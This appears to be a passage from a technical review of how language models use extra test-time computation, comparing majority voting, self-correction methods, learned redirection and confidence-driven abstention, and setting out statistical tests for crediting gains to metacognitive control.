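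Filler therefore explains only a small part of what reasoning traces do. Baherwani and colleagues call its benefit small compared with that of written reasoning on the same problems. On two-fact addition, filler closed 4% of DeepSeek V3's gap to a perfect score and 11% of Kimi K2's. A model allowed to write "tungsten 74, carbon 6, total 80" should close most of that gap. Filler did much better on the equations, closing 43% of DeepSeek V3's gap. But on most of these tasks dots work less well than sentences, so extra passes are not all that matters.

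### Repeated sampling and majority votes

A cruder way to use extra computation is to have the model attempt the same problem several times from scratch. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has a 93.6% chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, by the Pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. But this helps only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but most questions have no such check.

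In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program collects the final answers from several attempts at a question and returns the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability 0.6 on each independent attempt. With three attempts, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the vote is right with probability 0.648. Five votes raise this to 0.683, and with enough votes it approaches 1. If wrong answers differ from one another, as they often do in mathematics, the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

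The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every question. In practice, a model's attempts share the same gaps and misconceptions, so errors cluster on particular questions. A model that is right 90% of the time on half of the two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the other half again averages 60%. Voting over three attempts raises accuracy to 97.2% on the first half but lowers it to 21.6% on the second, so the average falls slightly, to 59.4%. With more votes, the average approaches 50%, because the majority answer becomes almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second.

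*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) measures this effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, solved 70.1% of a sample of GSM8K problems with one attempt and 80.9% with a vote over sixteen. If the model had had the same 70.1% chance on every problem, the right answer would have won an outright majority about 93% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter version, sixteen attempts raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.9% to 74.4%, and most of the gain came from the first few attempts. Repeated sampling improves accuracy with little compute, but the gains level off once the remaining errors are those the model makes consistently.

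### Self-correction at equal cost

Voting is a natural baseline for methods in which a model reconsiders its own work. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it, usually several times. In Reflexion, the model is prompted to judge whether its answer is correct and, if it judges the answer wrong, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Both methods make the output several times longer, so a fair test must compare them with voting over fresh attempts that use the same total number of tokens.

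Mirzaei recounts an earlier study by Huang and colleagues (2023), which found that models often did worse when asked to correct themselves without being told whether their first answer was right. Many of the gains others had reported came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues controlled what information the model received, but not how much computation it used.

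Mirzaei controlled both in a study of seven methods, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei generated sixteen separate attempts at each question and used random subsets of them to calculate how accurate voting would be at different token counts. Mirzaei then compared each method's accuracy with that of voting at the same average token count, including the tokens the method spent on critiques and reflections. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals that reflect the limited number of questions. A negative figure means voting was more accurate.

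| Model and test | Self-Refine | Reflexion as published | Reflexion, forced to retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) | +3.9 (−1.2 to +8.9) | −5.0 (−11.1 to +1.1) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) | +1.7 (−3.2 to +6.8) | −9.0 (−15.3 to −2.7) |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) | −1.4 (−5.0 to +2.0) | −5.3 (−9.6 to −1.3) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) | −1.5 (−7.0 to +4.1) | −4.2 (−10.3 to +1.8) |
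| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) | not run | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) | not run | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

In 36 comparisons across all seven methods, no method did significantly better than voting, and in ten the method did significantly worse, after a correction for testing several methods on the same questions. Only two of those ten differences remained significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. The consistent direction of the results is therefore more persuasive than most of the individual results.

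Self-correction looks worse in the raw scores than in the differences. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single ordinary attempt, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. Forced Reflexion never beat a single attempt. These results also count against the simplest sceptical view, that longer output helps whatever it contains. Three rounds of self-criticism made the output much longer without improving accuracy, while the same tokens spent on independent attempts would have raised accuracy by several points.

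Only Mirzaei's forced variant of Reflexion, which always runs three rounds of reflection and retrying, did significantly worse than voting. The published method, which retries only when the model rates its own answer incorrect, did not differ significantly from voting. But the smallest model rated its answer correct on every question, so it never retried. The 3-billion-parameter model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions, and scored about as well as voting with the same amount of computation. Mirzaei points out that anyone testing a method with optional steps should report how often the model uses them.

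Another method isolates the model's judgement more cleanly. It generates eight attempts and asks the model to pick the best. Mirzaei compared the model's choice with the most common answer among the same eight attempts. The most common answer scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher with the two smaller models, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher with the largest, which is within the margin of error. The largest model agreed with the majority more often, but it was still not a good judge of the difficult cases. When it disagreed with the majority and one of them was right, the majority was right at least two thirds of the time.

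These results cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The Qwen2.5 models are small, date from 2024 and are not reasoning models, and today's leading models are far better. Mirzaei cites an earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues that included GPT-4. Voting tended to win there too, but the comparison reported no uncertainty intervals. Both of Mirzaei's tests have short answers that a program can compare, which voting requires. An essay has no majority answer, but a critique might improve it in many small ways.

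A cap of 1,024 tokens on each piece of output also favoured voting on MATH-500, because a vote can still give the right answer when a few attempts are unfinished. Mirzaei repeated the analysis for the 7-billion-parameter model on the 109 questions that every method finished. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, and letting the model pick the best attempt became significantly better than voting, by 2.7 points. Those questions are probably easier than average, so neither analysis is conclusive.

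### Forced continuation and learned redirection

Software can also lengthen a trace that the model would have ended. In budget forcing, the software adds a word such as "Wait" when the model tries to stop, and the model then continues. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, note that this made s1, the system that introduced the method in 2025, more accurate. Because the software overrides the model's decision to stop, this gain can't be credited to the model's own timing.

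Which word is added seems to matter little. Jeon and colleagues took failed traces by Qwen3-4B, cut them off at various points, and let the model continue after "Wait", "Hmm", "turtle" or "banana". The success rate was about the same for every word and close to the rate with no added word. They got much better results by ending the model's turn and putting the added text in a new user message, after which the model was more likely to change its approach.

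They built a correction method, UPTURN, on this observation. A small trained network reads a finished attempt and estimates whether it is wrong. If so, a second network picks a paragraph break, and the software deletes everything after it and inserts the user message "Resolve this concisely." The model then continues from there within the original token limit. The two networks have 66,000 and 130,000 parameters and take the internal states of a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model as input. The reasoning model needs no further training.

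Jeon and colleagues tested UPTURN with four open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. They compared 32 ordinary attempts per question with 16 attempts plus up to 16 corrections. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. They also set it against other ways of correcting the same attempts, using three of the models:

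| Method | Accuracy, corrections up to 8,192 tokens | Accuracy, corrections up to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| SCoRe, which trains the model to revise | not run | 52.3% |
| AlphaOne, which inserts words such as "wait" | 32.6% | 55.0% |
| CyclicReflex, which makes such words more or less likely | 35.7% | 57.2% |
| UPTURN | 59.8% | 62.2% |

This is good evidence that some ways of revising are better than others under the same compute limit. It is weaker evidence against repeated sampling, because the 37.1% is the average success rate of single attempts, which stays the same on average whether one draws 16 or 32. A fairer comparison lets the first small network choose one final answer from each pool, which gives 52.0% for the ordinary attempts and 63.0% for UPTURN. That 11-point gain is still large, and in a timed run with Qwen3-4B, UPTURN also generated 36%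 fewer tokens per question than the 32 ordinary attempts.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the tight token limit. The models often ran out of tokens before they gave an answer, and an instruction to be concise helps prevent that. When Jeon and colleagues raised the limit on each attempt to about 16,000 tokens, the gain in average accuracy for the two Qwen3 models fell to around 5 points. At about 24,000, ordinary attempts did as well or slightly better. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which writes especially long traces, kept a gain of 7 points. SR²AM's advantage over its baseline may have a similar cause, because the baseline kept running out of context.

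In UPTURN, small networks make the decisions and the reasoning model only carries them out, so it is not a self-managed loop either. Its experiments still suggest which decisions are worth making. Cutting a trace at the learned position worked better than cutting it at a random paragraph break or starting again. Choosing which attempts to correct made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 55.3% when the software corrected the 79% that looked doubtful and 55.2% when it corrected all of them.

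## How to tell control from added computation

A system like UPTURN can monitor the reasoning, act on what it finds, and still owe its accuracy to something else. To credit a gain to metacognitive control, one has to show four things:

1. The model has a signal about the state of its own reasoning, and the signal carries information. For example, answers that it rates as likely to be right are right more often than the others.
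2. The amount or kind of reasoning depends on that signal.
3. The dependence is causal, so changing the signal changes the reasoning even when the question stays the same.
4. The dependence improves results at equal cost.

The signal could be a stated confidence, a remark in the trace or a pattern in the model's internal states. It isn't always informative. The smallest model in Mirzaei's study, for example, rated all its answers correct. A hard question can lower a model's confidence and lengthen its trace even if confidence has no effect on length, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other.

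Requiring better results from the same amount of computation is a stricter test of control than Nelson and Narens applied. Their students stopped studying when they could recall only half the items, but they were still exercising control, even if they did it badly. The stricter test is needed here because proponents and sceptics disagree about what produces the gains.

### Four systems that fall short

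Varied trace lengths and a higher score don't show that a system judges when to stop. Suppose a program ends a reasoning trace at random, with a probability of one in ten after each paragraph. Its traces will average ten paragraphs, with some far longer than others, and it will probably beat a model that answers immediately, even though it uses no signal to decide when to stop.

A system that sets its effort from keywords is harder to dismiss, but it ignores the model's ability and progress. Suppose it reasons at length when a question contains "prove" or "integral", and briefly when it contains "capital of". These words do predict difficulty, the system's effort causally depends on them, and it may well outscore a system that distributes the same number of tokens at random. But if a developer trained the model until it found integrals easy, the system would still reason at length about them.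 It would also reason for the same length whether its first line of algebra was right or wrong. Wen and colleagues object to budgets set from the question alone because the reasoning a problem needs depends on which model is solving it and how far it has got.

In MetaCtrl, an outside program does control the reasoning. The controller reads another model's trace, so it has information about how the reasoning is going, and it seems to use that information. It chose "continue" 65.8% of the time on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 77.2% of the time on the hardest. If this is metacognitive control, the two models exercise it together, and the reasoning model has not shown it on its own.

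Outside control can also reduce accuracy. When Wen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 Luna the controller of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, traces on MATH-500 became 53.6% shorter, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.4%. With MetaCtrl, accuracy rose to 88.0%. That result doesn't show how much the timing of the instructions mattered, because the main comparisons don't include a controller that issues the same mix of instructions at random.

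The last system always plans, regardless of any signal, so its decision to plan shows no control, even if the plans look thoughtful. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) similarly prompted models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work on every question. With these prompts, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, fell on GSM8K from 80.7% with a direct prompt to 69.6%. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, stayed at about 92%. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

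With the fixed stages, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on CorrectBench, where a model has to find and correct errors, rose from 52.9% to 68.1%. But a plain request to reason step by step raised it to 75.0%, so the gain can't be attributed to the stages themselves. A fixed routine could still contain some control. If a model rewrites its solution because the monitoring stage found a mistake, the rewriting may meet all four conditions even though the decision to monitor does not.

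### The value of computation

The four conditions leave open how much a system ought to reason. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, treated a step of reasoning as an action with a benefit and a cost. Before the step, the system has beliefs b and would choose whichever action looks best given b. The step, c, may change those beliefs to b′. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of computation as:

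VOC(c, b) = E[max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c)

Here U is utility, a measure of how good the outcome is. Each "max" picks the action with the highest expected utility, and the outer E averages over the beliefs that the step might produce. A rational system takes the step with the highest value and stops reasoning when no step has a positive value.

Suppose a right answer earns a prize of 10, and a model's preferred answer has a 0.70 chance of being right. A check that costs 0.3 would raise the model's chance of answering correctly to 0.75. The expected prize would rise from 7.0 to 7.5, so the check is worth making, with a net value of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

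The improvement comes entirely from cases in which the model changes its answer. Suppose B is the only other possible answer. The check has a 90% chance of supporting A, which makes A 75% likely, and a 10% chance of supporting B, which makes B 75% likely. On average A is still 70% likely (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), so a model that answered A regardless would gain nothing. A model that switches to B when the check supports it is right 75% of the time. If the check could only move A's probability to somewhere between 60% and 80%, it would never change the answer, and its value would be −0.3. Much of the rechecking in long traces may be similarly unable to change the answer.

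The value of a step also depends on the stakes. With a prize of 5, the same check would bring in 0.25 and cost 0.3, so the model should skip it. But looking only one step ahead can mislead, because finding an error may be worthless unless the model also makes another attempt. The two steps can then be worth taking together even if the first has a negative value by itself.

De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt to train language models on this principle. They had a model write four traces for each training question and scored each trace as follows:

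reward = log P(right answer | question, trace) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × length

The difference between the logarithms measures how much the trace raises the probability of the right answer, and γ is the penalty per token. De Sabbata and colleagues kept the traces that scored at least the average for their question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. Because they compared traces only within a question, the middle term cancels out, and a longer trace scores higher only if its gain in log probability exceeds the penalty for its extra tokens. A short trace therefore scores higher on an easy question, where short and long traces both leave the right answer nearly certain, but a long one may score higher on a hard question.

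This reward differs slightly from the value of computation, which is a forecast made before the step. De Sabbata and colleagues calculated the reward after the step, using the correct answer, and relied on training to teach the model when reasoning would be worthwhile.

The experiments used two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, both now far behind the best. They compared the method with STaR, which trains a model on its successful traces whatever their length. The new reward cut reasoning tokens by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. Accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

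De Sabbata and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to adapt their reasoning or merely to reason less. They separated easy questions, which a model could answer without a reasoning trace, from hard ones, which it could not. The smaller model wrote 50% less on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34% less under STaR, so it had become more selective. The larger model wrote 36% less on the easy questions under both methods, so it had learned to write less on easy and hard questions alike. Even the smaller model could have been following a keyword rule that set its effort by subject, because the questions came from science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

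### Volume and allocation

The gain from a self-managed loop has two parts. Volume is the gain the extra computation would produce if the system spread it over problems at random, and allocation is any further gain from directing it to the problems where it helps most.

In a hypothetical test, a model faces 50 easy problems, which it solves with probability 0.95 per attempt, and 50 hard ones, which it solves with probability 0.40. It tries each problem once and then has 50 extra attempts, at most one per problem. The example assumes that the model recognises every correct answer it produces, so a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, as in Pass@k. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) calls this measure "coverage".

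A second attempt helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p). That is 0.0475 for an easy problem and 0.24 for a hard one.

| Where the 50 extra attempts go | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra attempts | 47.5 | 20.0 | 67.5 |
| Problems chosen at random | 48.7 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Hard problems only | 47.5 | 32.0 | 79.5 |

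Giving the extra attempts to the hard problems raises the total by 12 points. Distributing them at random would have raised it by 7.2, so only the remaining 4.8 points come from how the attempts were allocated. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly credit all 12 points to the model's judgement.

A model with bad judgement would also look good in that comparison. If it used 40 of the extra attempts on easy problems and only 10 on hard ones, it would solve 71.8 problems, which is 4.3 more than with single attempts but 2.9 fewer than with the extra attempts assigned at random.

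A second attempt raises the chance of success by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate of a single attempt. This gain is largest when p is 0.5, so the hardest problems are not always the best place for extra attempts. If the hard problems had a success rate of only 0.02, a second attempt would add 0.0196, less than half of what it adds on an easy one. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this pattern for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all now outdated. With a budget of three attempts per question, a learned allocation scored 5.2 to 6.4 points higher on a mathematics benchmark than an equal split. Scores levelled off beyond that budget because more attempts could not help on questions that were already easy or out of reach.

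The example also assumes that the model always selects the best of its answers. If it picked one of its two attempts at random, second attempts would not help and every row of the table would total 67.5. Real systems select answers with accuracy between random and perfect, so a better selection method can look like better allocation. To guard against this, *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes a comparison system that uses the same selection method but always makes eight attempts.

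### Six tests

Each of the tests below addresses a different rival explanation. The last two concern foresight.

| Test | Procedure | Explanation that a positive result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-cost comparison | Give a simpler method the same tokens, attempts or money | The system gained only from volume |
| Random allocation | Spread the same total computation over problems at random | Any distribution would have done as well |
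| Intervention on the signal | Raise or lower the signal without changing the question | Difficulty drives both the signal and the effort |
| Changed stakes or budgets | Change what a question is worth, or how much the model may spend | Effort is a fixed response to the question |
| Removal of the lookahead text | Take out the written predictions before the model chooses | The predictions have no influence on the choice |
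| Scoring of predicted states | Compare the predictions with what happens | The predictions are wrong or empty |

Whether two methods use equal computation depends on how computation is measured. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with budget forcing, which made one attempt per question, and with Self-Refine, which averaged 1.5. Budget forcing still cost more, at $0.67 per question against $0.45, because its attempts were so long. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure when their lengths differ. A fair count also includes the tokens a system uses to plan and to rate itself.

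The cleanest way to create a random allocation for comparison is to record how much computation the system used on each problem, then shuffle those amounts among the problems. This preserves the total and the spread, and removes only the match between problem and effort. But the keyword system would pass this test, because the computation it uses follows difficulty. Ruling it out requires also comparing the system with a program that sees only the question. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) includes such a comparison, in which Gemini 3 Flash estimates each question's difficulty and the software divides roughly the same number of tokens accordingly.

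Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened directly on a model's confidence signal. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that newer ones have overtaken, multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They averaged its internal states over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the model's states, or subtracted it, while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. The questions were the same, so their difficulty and wording can't explain the change.

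Kumaran and colleagues' method of identifying confidence has a weakness. They sorted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added may partly encode an inclination to abstain. Changing that inclination directly would change a model's behaviour even if the model did no monitoring. They estimate that shifts in confidence accounted for about two thirds of the effect, but their measure of those shifts also includes the probability of abstaining, so the estimate doesn't settle how much of the effect came from confidence.

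Changing how many points a question is worth tests for control without access to a model's internal states. A model that weighs the benefit of more reasoning against the effort should work harder when a question is worth more points. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that effort barely followed point values in seven DeepSeek and Qwen models. Even if effort did rise with points, a model might be responding to a large number as it would to a keyword. Better evidence would be extra effort on high-point questions where the model is unsure and further work might help.

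Removing predictions also removes tokens, as it did in SR²AM's ablation, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either the predictions or the extra computation. Replacing each prediction with neutral text of the same length removes the prediction without shortening the output. Replacing it with a false prediction is more informative. If the model then makes the choice that would be best if the false prediction were true, the prediction must have influenced the choice.

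Prediction scores need a baseline, because in a game where most actions leave most objects unchanged, predicting "nothing changes" will often be right. CRUXEval-O, one of the benchmarks Elenjical and colleagues used, requires the exact output of a short program, which is much harder to guess. Llama-3-8B was right about 5% of the time when it answered directly and 26% when it reasoned step by step. Such scores show that a model can predict, but its actions might not depend on those predictions, so scoring has to be combined with removing or replacing them.

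### How many questions a test needs

These tests compare a system with a close rival, so the differences are often small. Cao and colleagues' system, which decides when to retry from the model's ratings of itself, solved 47.0% of 100 questions, against 45.7% with the same number of retries placed at random. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed to detect such a difference reliably:

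n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The difference, δ, is 0.013. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. V is the variance of the difference for a single question, or for a pair of questions if the two systems answer different ones.

If the systems answer different questions, V is the sum of their variances, 0.47 × 0.53 + 0.457 × 0.543, or 0.497, and n is about 23,000 questions for each system.

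If both systems answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which system is better. V is then roughly the share of questions that only one system gets right. If that share is 10%, n falls to about 4,600. Only one system would be right on about 460 of those questions, the better one on about 260 and the other on about 200.

With 100 questions and the same 10% share, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect is 2.80 × √(0.10 / 100), or 8.9 points. Cao and colleagues' system differs from random retries by 1.3 points, which is consistent with either no benefit from allocation or a considerable one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) argues more generally that a finding of "no significant difference" on 200 questions establishes very little.

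A 10% share may be too low. In a worked example from the same paper, 35 of 200 questions (17.5%) changed outcome, and at that rate detecting a difference of 1.3 points would require about 8,100 questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models and found that using the same questions for both models typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. The fivefold reduction assumed here is near the top of the range.

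Two runs of the same system can also produce different results by chance. On a problem that a model solves 40% of the time, two independent attempts have different outcomes 48% of the time. Experimenters can remove much of this noise by generating one pool of attempts for both systems to draw from, so that results differ only where the systems allocate computation differently.

Averaging several answers to each question also helps, up to a point. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Averaging four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

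All these figures are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Larger effects take far fewer questions to detect. At the same 10% share, detecting the 4.8 points that allocation contributed in the example with easy and hard problems would take about 340.

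## Knowing one is unsure and acting on it

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models use their confidence to guide their behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they do, and Cao and colleagues conclude that they don't. Both agree that monitoring exists, since a model's confidence usually gives some indication of whether its answer is right. But Kumaran and colleagues tested for control by checking whether a model would decline to answer, while Cao and colleagues measured how long it reasoned.

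### What makes a confidence rating good

Discrimination is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and calibration is how closely they match how often the model is right. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by rating and take the gap between each group's average rating and the share of its answers that were right. The average of these gaps, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

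Suppose a model rates five answers at 90% and gets four of them right, and rates five others at 60% and gets two right. Its 6 right and 4 wrong answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs, the same rating in 10 and the lower rating in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. The ratings are 10 points too high in the first group and 20 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15. If the model had rated the two groups at 40% and 10% instead, the AUROC would still be 0.71, but the calibration error would be 0.35.

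A fixed rule such as "try again if confidence is below 70%" needs calibrated ratings. If a developer can fit a separate cut-off for each model, good discrimination is enough.

Cao and colleagues gave nine models 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model rated its chance of success before starting and its answer afterwards. The table shows how good the second rating was for seven of the models.

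| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.756 | 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.873 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.829 | 0.455 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 |

With 100 problems, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so many of the differences in the middle column could be due to chance. The differences in calibration are much larger. GPT-OSS separated its right and wrong answers best, yet its ratings were off by 41 points on average. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the paper's tests of both properties, so Cao and colleagues used it for their main experiment. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

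### Abstaining when invited

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. The four models wrote no reasoning traces in these experiments, and newer models have since surpassed them. The study had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. Kumaran and colleagues measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave its choice, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on separate questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

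The second phase added a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and advised the models that it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. It was less likely to decline a question if it had been more confident in the first phase, when declining was not an option. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant material on Wikipedia, so the model was probably not following a simple keyword rule.

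Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. That estimate is uncertain, because the coefficients they report for a regression on confidence alone put this point near 56%. In either case, GPT-4o shifted gradually from declining to answering as confidence rose. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points.

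GPT-4o's abstentions were not very selective. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, compared with about 63.7% if it had declined the same number at random. Had it answered the declined questions as it did in the first phase, it would have been right on about 60% of them (33.7 out of 56.6 percentage points). So its confidence influenced which questions it declined, but this raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 5 points.

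The third phase, the steering experiment, added a confidence direction to Gemma 3 27B's internal states. The model's abstention rate was 28.2% without steering and ranged from 7.0% to 66.5% with it.

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, though not at the right points. A model that is 80% confident should answer at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, the DeepSeek model was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was about 76%, which is close. Gemma 3 27B reached this point at about 54% and GPT-4o at about 46%, so both were declining questions they should have answered under the instruction.

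How often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt rather than its usual behaviour.

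### What the steering changed

The steering experiment is the strongest evidence that confidence causes abstention. But Kumaran and colleagues built the added direction from the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in declining, so it may partly encode an inclination to abstain.

They compared a group of questions with a large gap and a group with a small gap. Average confidence in the best answer was 0.64 in the large-gap group and 0.29 in the small-gap group, a difference of 0.35. Average confidence in declining was 0.12 and 0.27, a difference of 0.15. Confidence in the best answer therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the contrast between the groups, and confidence in declining for the other 30%. These two contributions are hard to separate because the probabilities of the five options add up to one.

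Kumaran and colleagues chose this contrast deliberately, because they wanted the form of confidence that the model uses when it chooses between answering and declining. Only the second phase offered that choice, and researchers normally take a steering direction from the setting where they will apply it. Matching the settings is a reasonable way to get a strong effect, but it doesn't answer the objection.

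They also estimated how the steering worked by dividing its effect into several paths. One unit of steering shifted confidence towards the real answers by 0.11, and each unit of that shift lowered the log-odds of declining by 5.15. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about −0.55, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. Another 26.2% went through a change in how often the model declined at a given level of confidence. But the measured shift in confidence includes the change in the probability of declining, so the 67.1% doesn't answer the question either.

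A follow-up study by the lead author partly answers the objection. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 4 31B answer questions and then, in a separate step, rate its confidence in words. The model had not yet seen any option to decline. Kumaran derived a direction from its internal states just after it answered, comparing the 100 questions with the highest ratings to the 100 with the lowest. He then removed the part of this direction that overlapped with confidence read from token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction still made it decline more often on 200 test questions. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because it rarely declined anyway.

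This direction can't encode a response to a fifth option that wasn't there. However, the same study raises a new doubt about what the model is monitoring. A probe reading Gemma 4's internal states just after the answer could predict whether the model would later stand by it with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicting whether the answer was right was much harder, at about 0.66. Across four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated confidence also predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

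A gap like this would appear even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because a decision made by comparing a rating with a threshold follows the rating. To check for this, Kumaran took four models without reasoning traces and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Part of a model's stated confidence therefore seems to be a readiness to commit to its answer, whether or not the answer is right, so a model can act on its confidence consistently and still decline the wrong questions.

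### When wrong answers cost more

Abstention is a form of restraint only if the model declines when an answer isn't worth the risk. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores 0. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, show that a model with confidence c should then answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. At 10 points the threshold is 91%, and at 100 it is 99%.

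Under the same scoring, GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' second phase scored 30.0 − 13.4λ per 100 questions when it could decline and 63.7 − 36.3λ when it had to answer. The option to decline helped only if λ was above about 1.5, and if λ was above about 2.2, GPT-4o would have done better to decline every question. Its judgement about when to answer therefore beat both always answering and always declining only over a narrow range of penalties.

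Wang and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, three sets of questions and stated the penalty in the prompt, varying it up to 100. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of the hard questions. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Stronger models have appeared since the study.

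They then applied the formula outside the model, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. Declining every question would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten, and declining the same number of questions at random would also have reduced the losses, so the improvement isn't evidence that stated confidence picked the right questions to decline.

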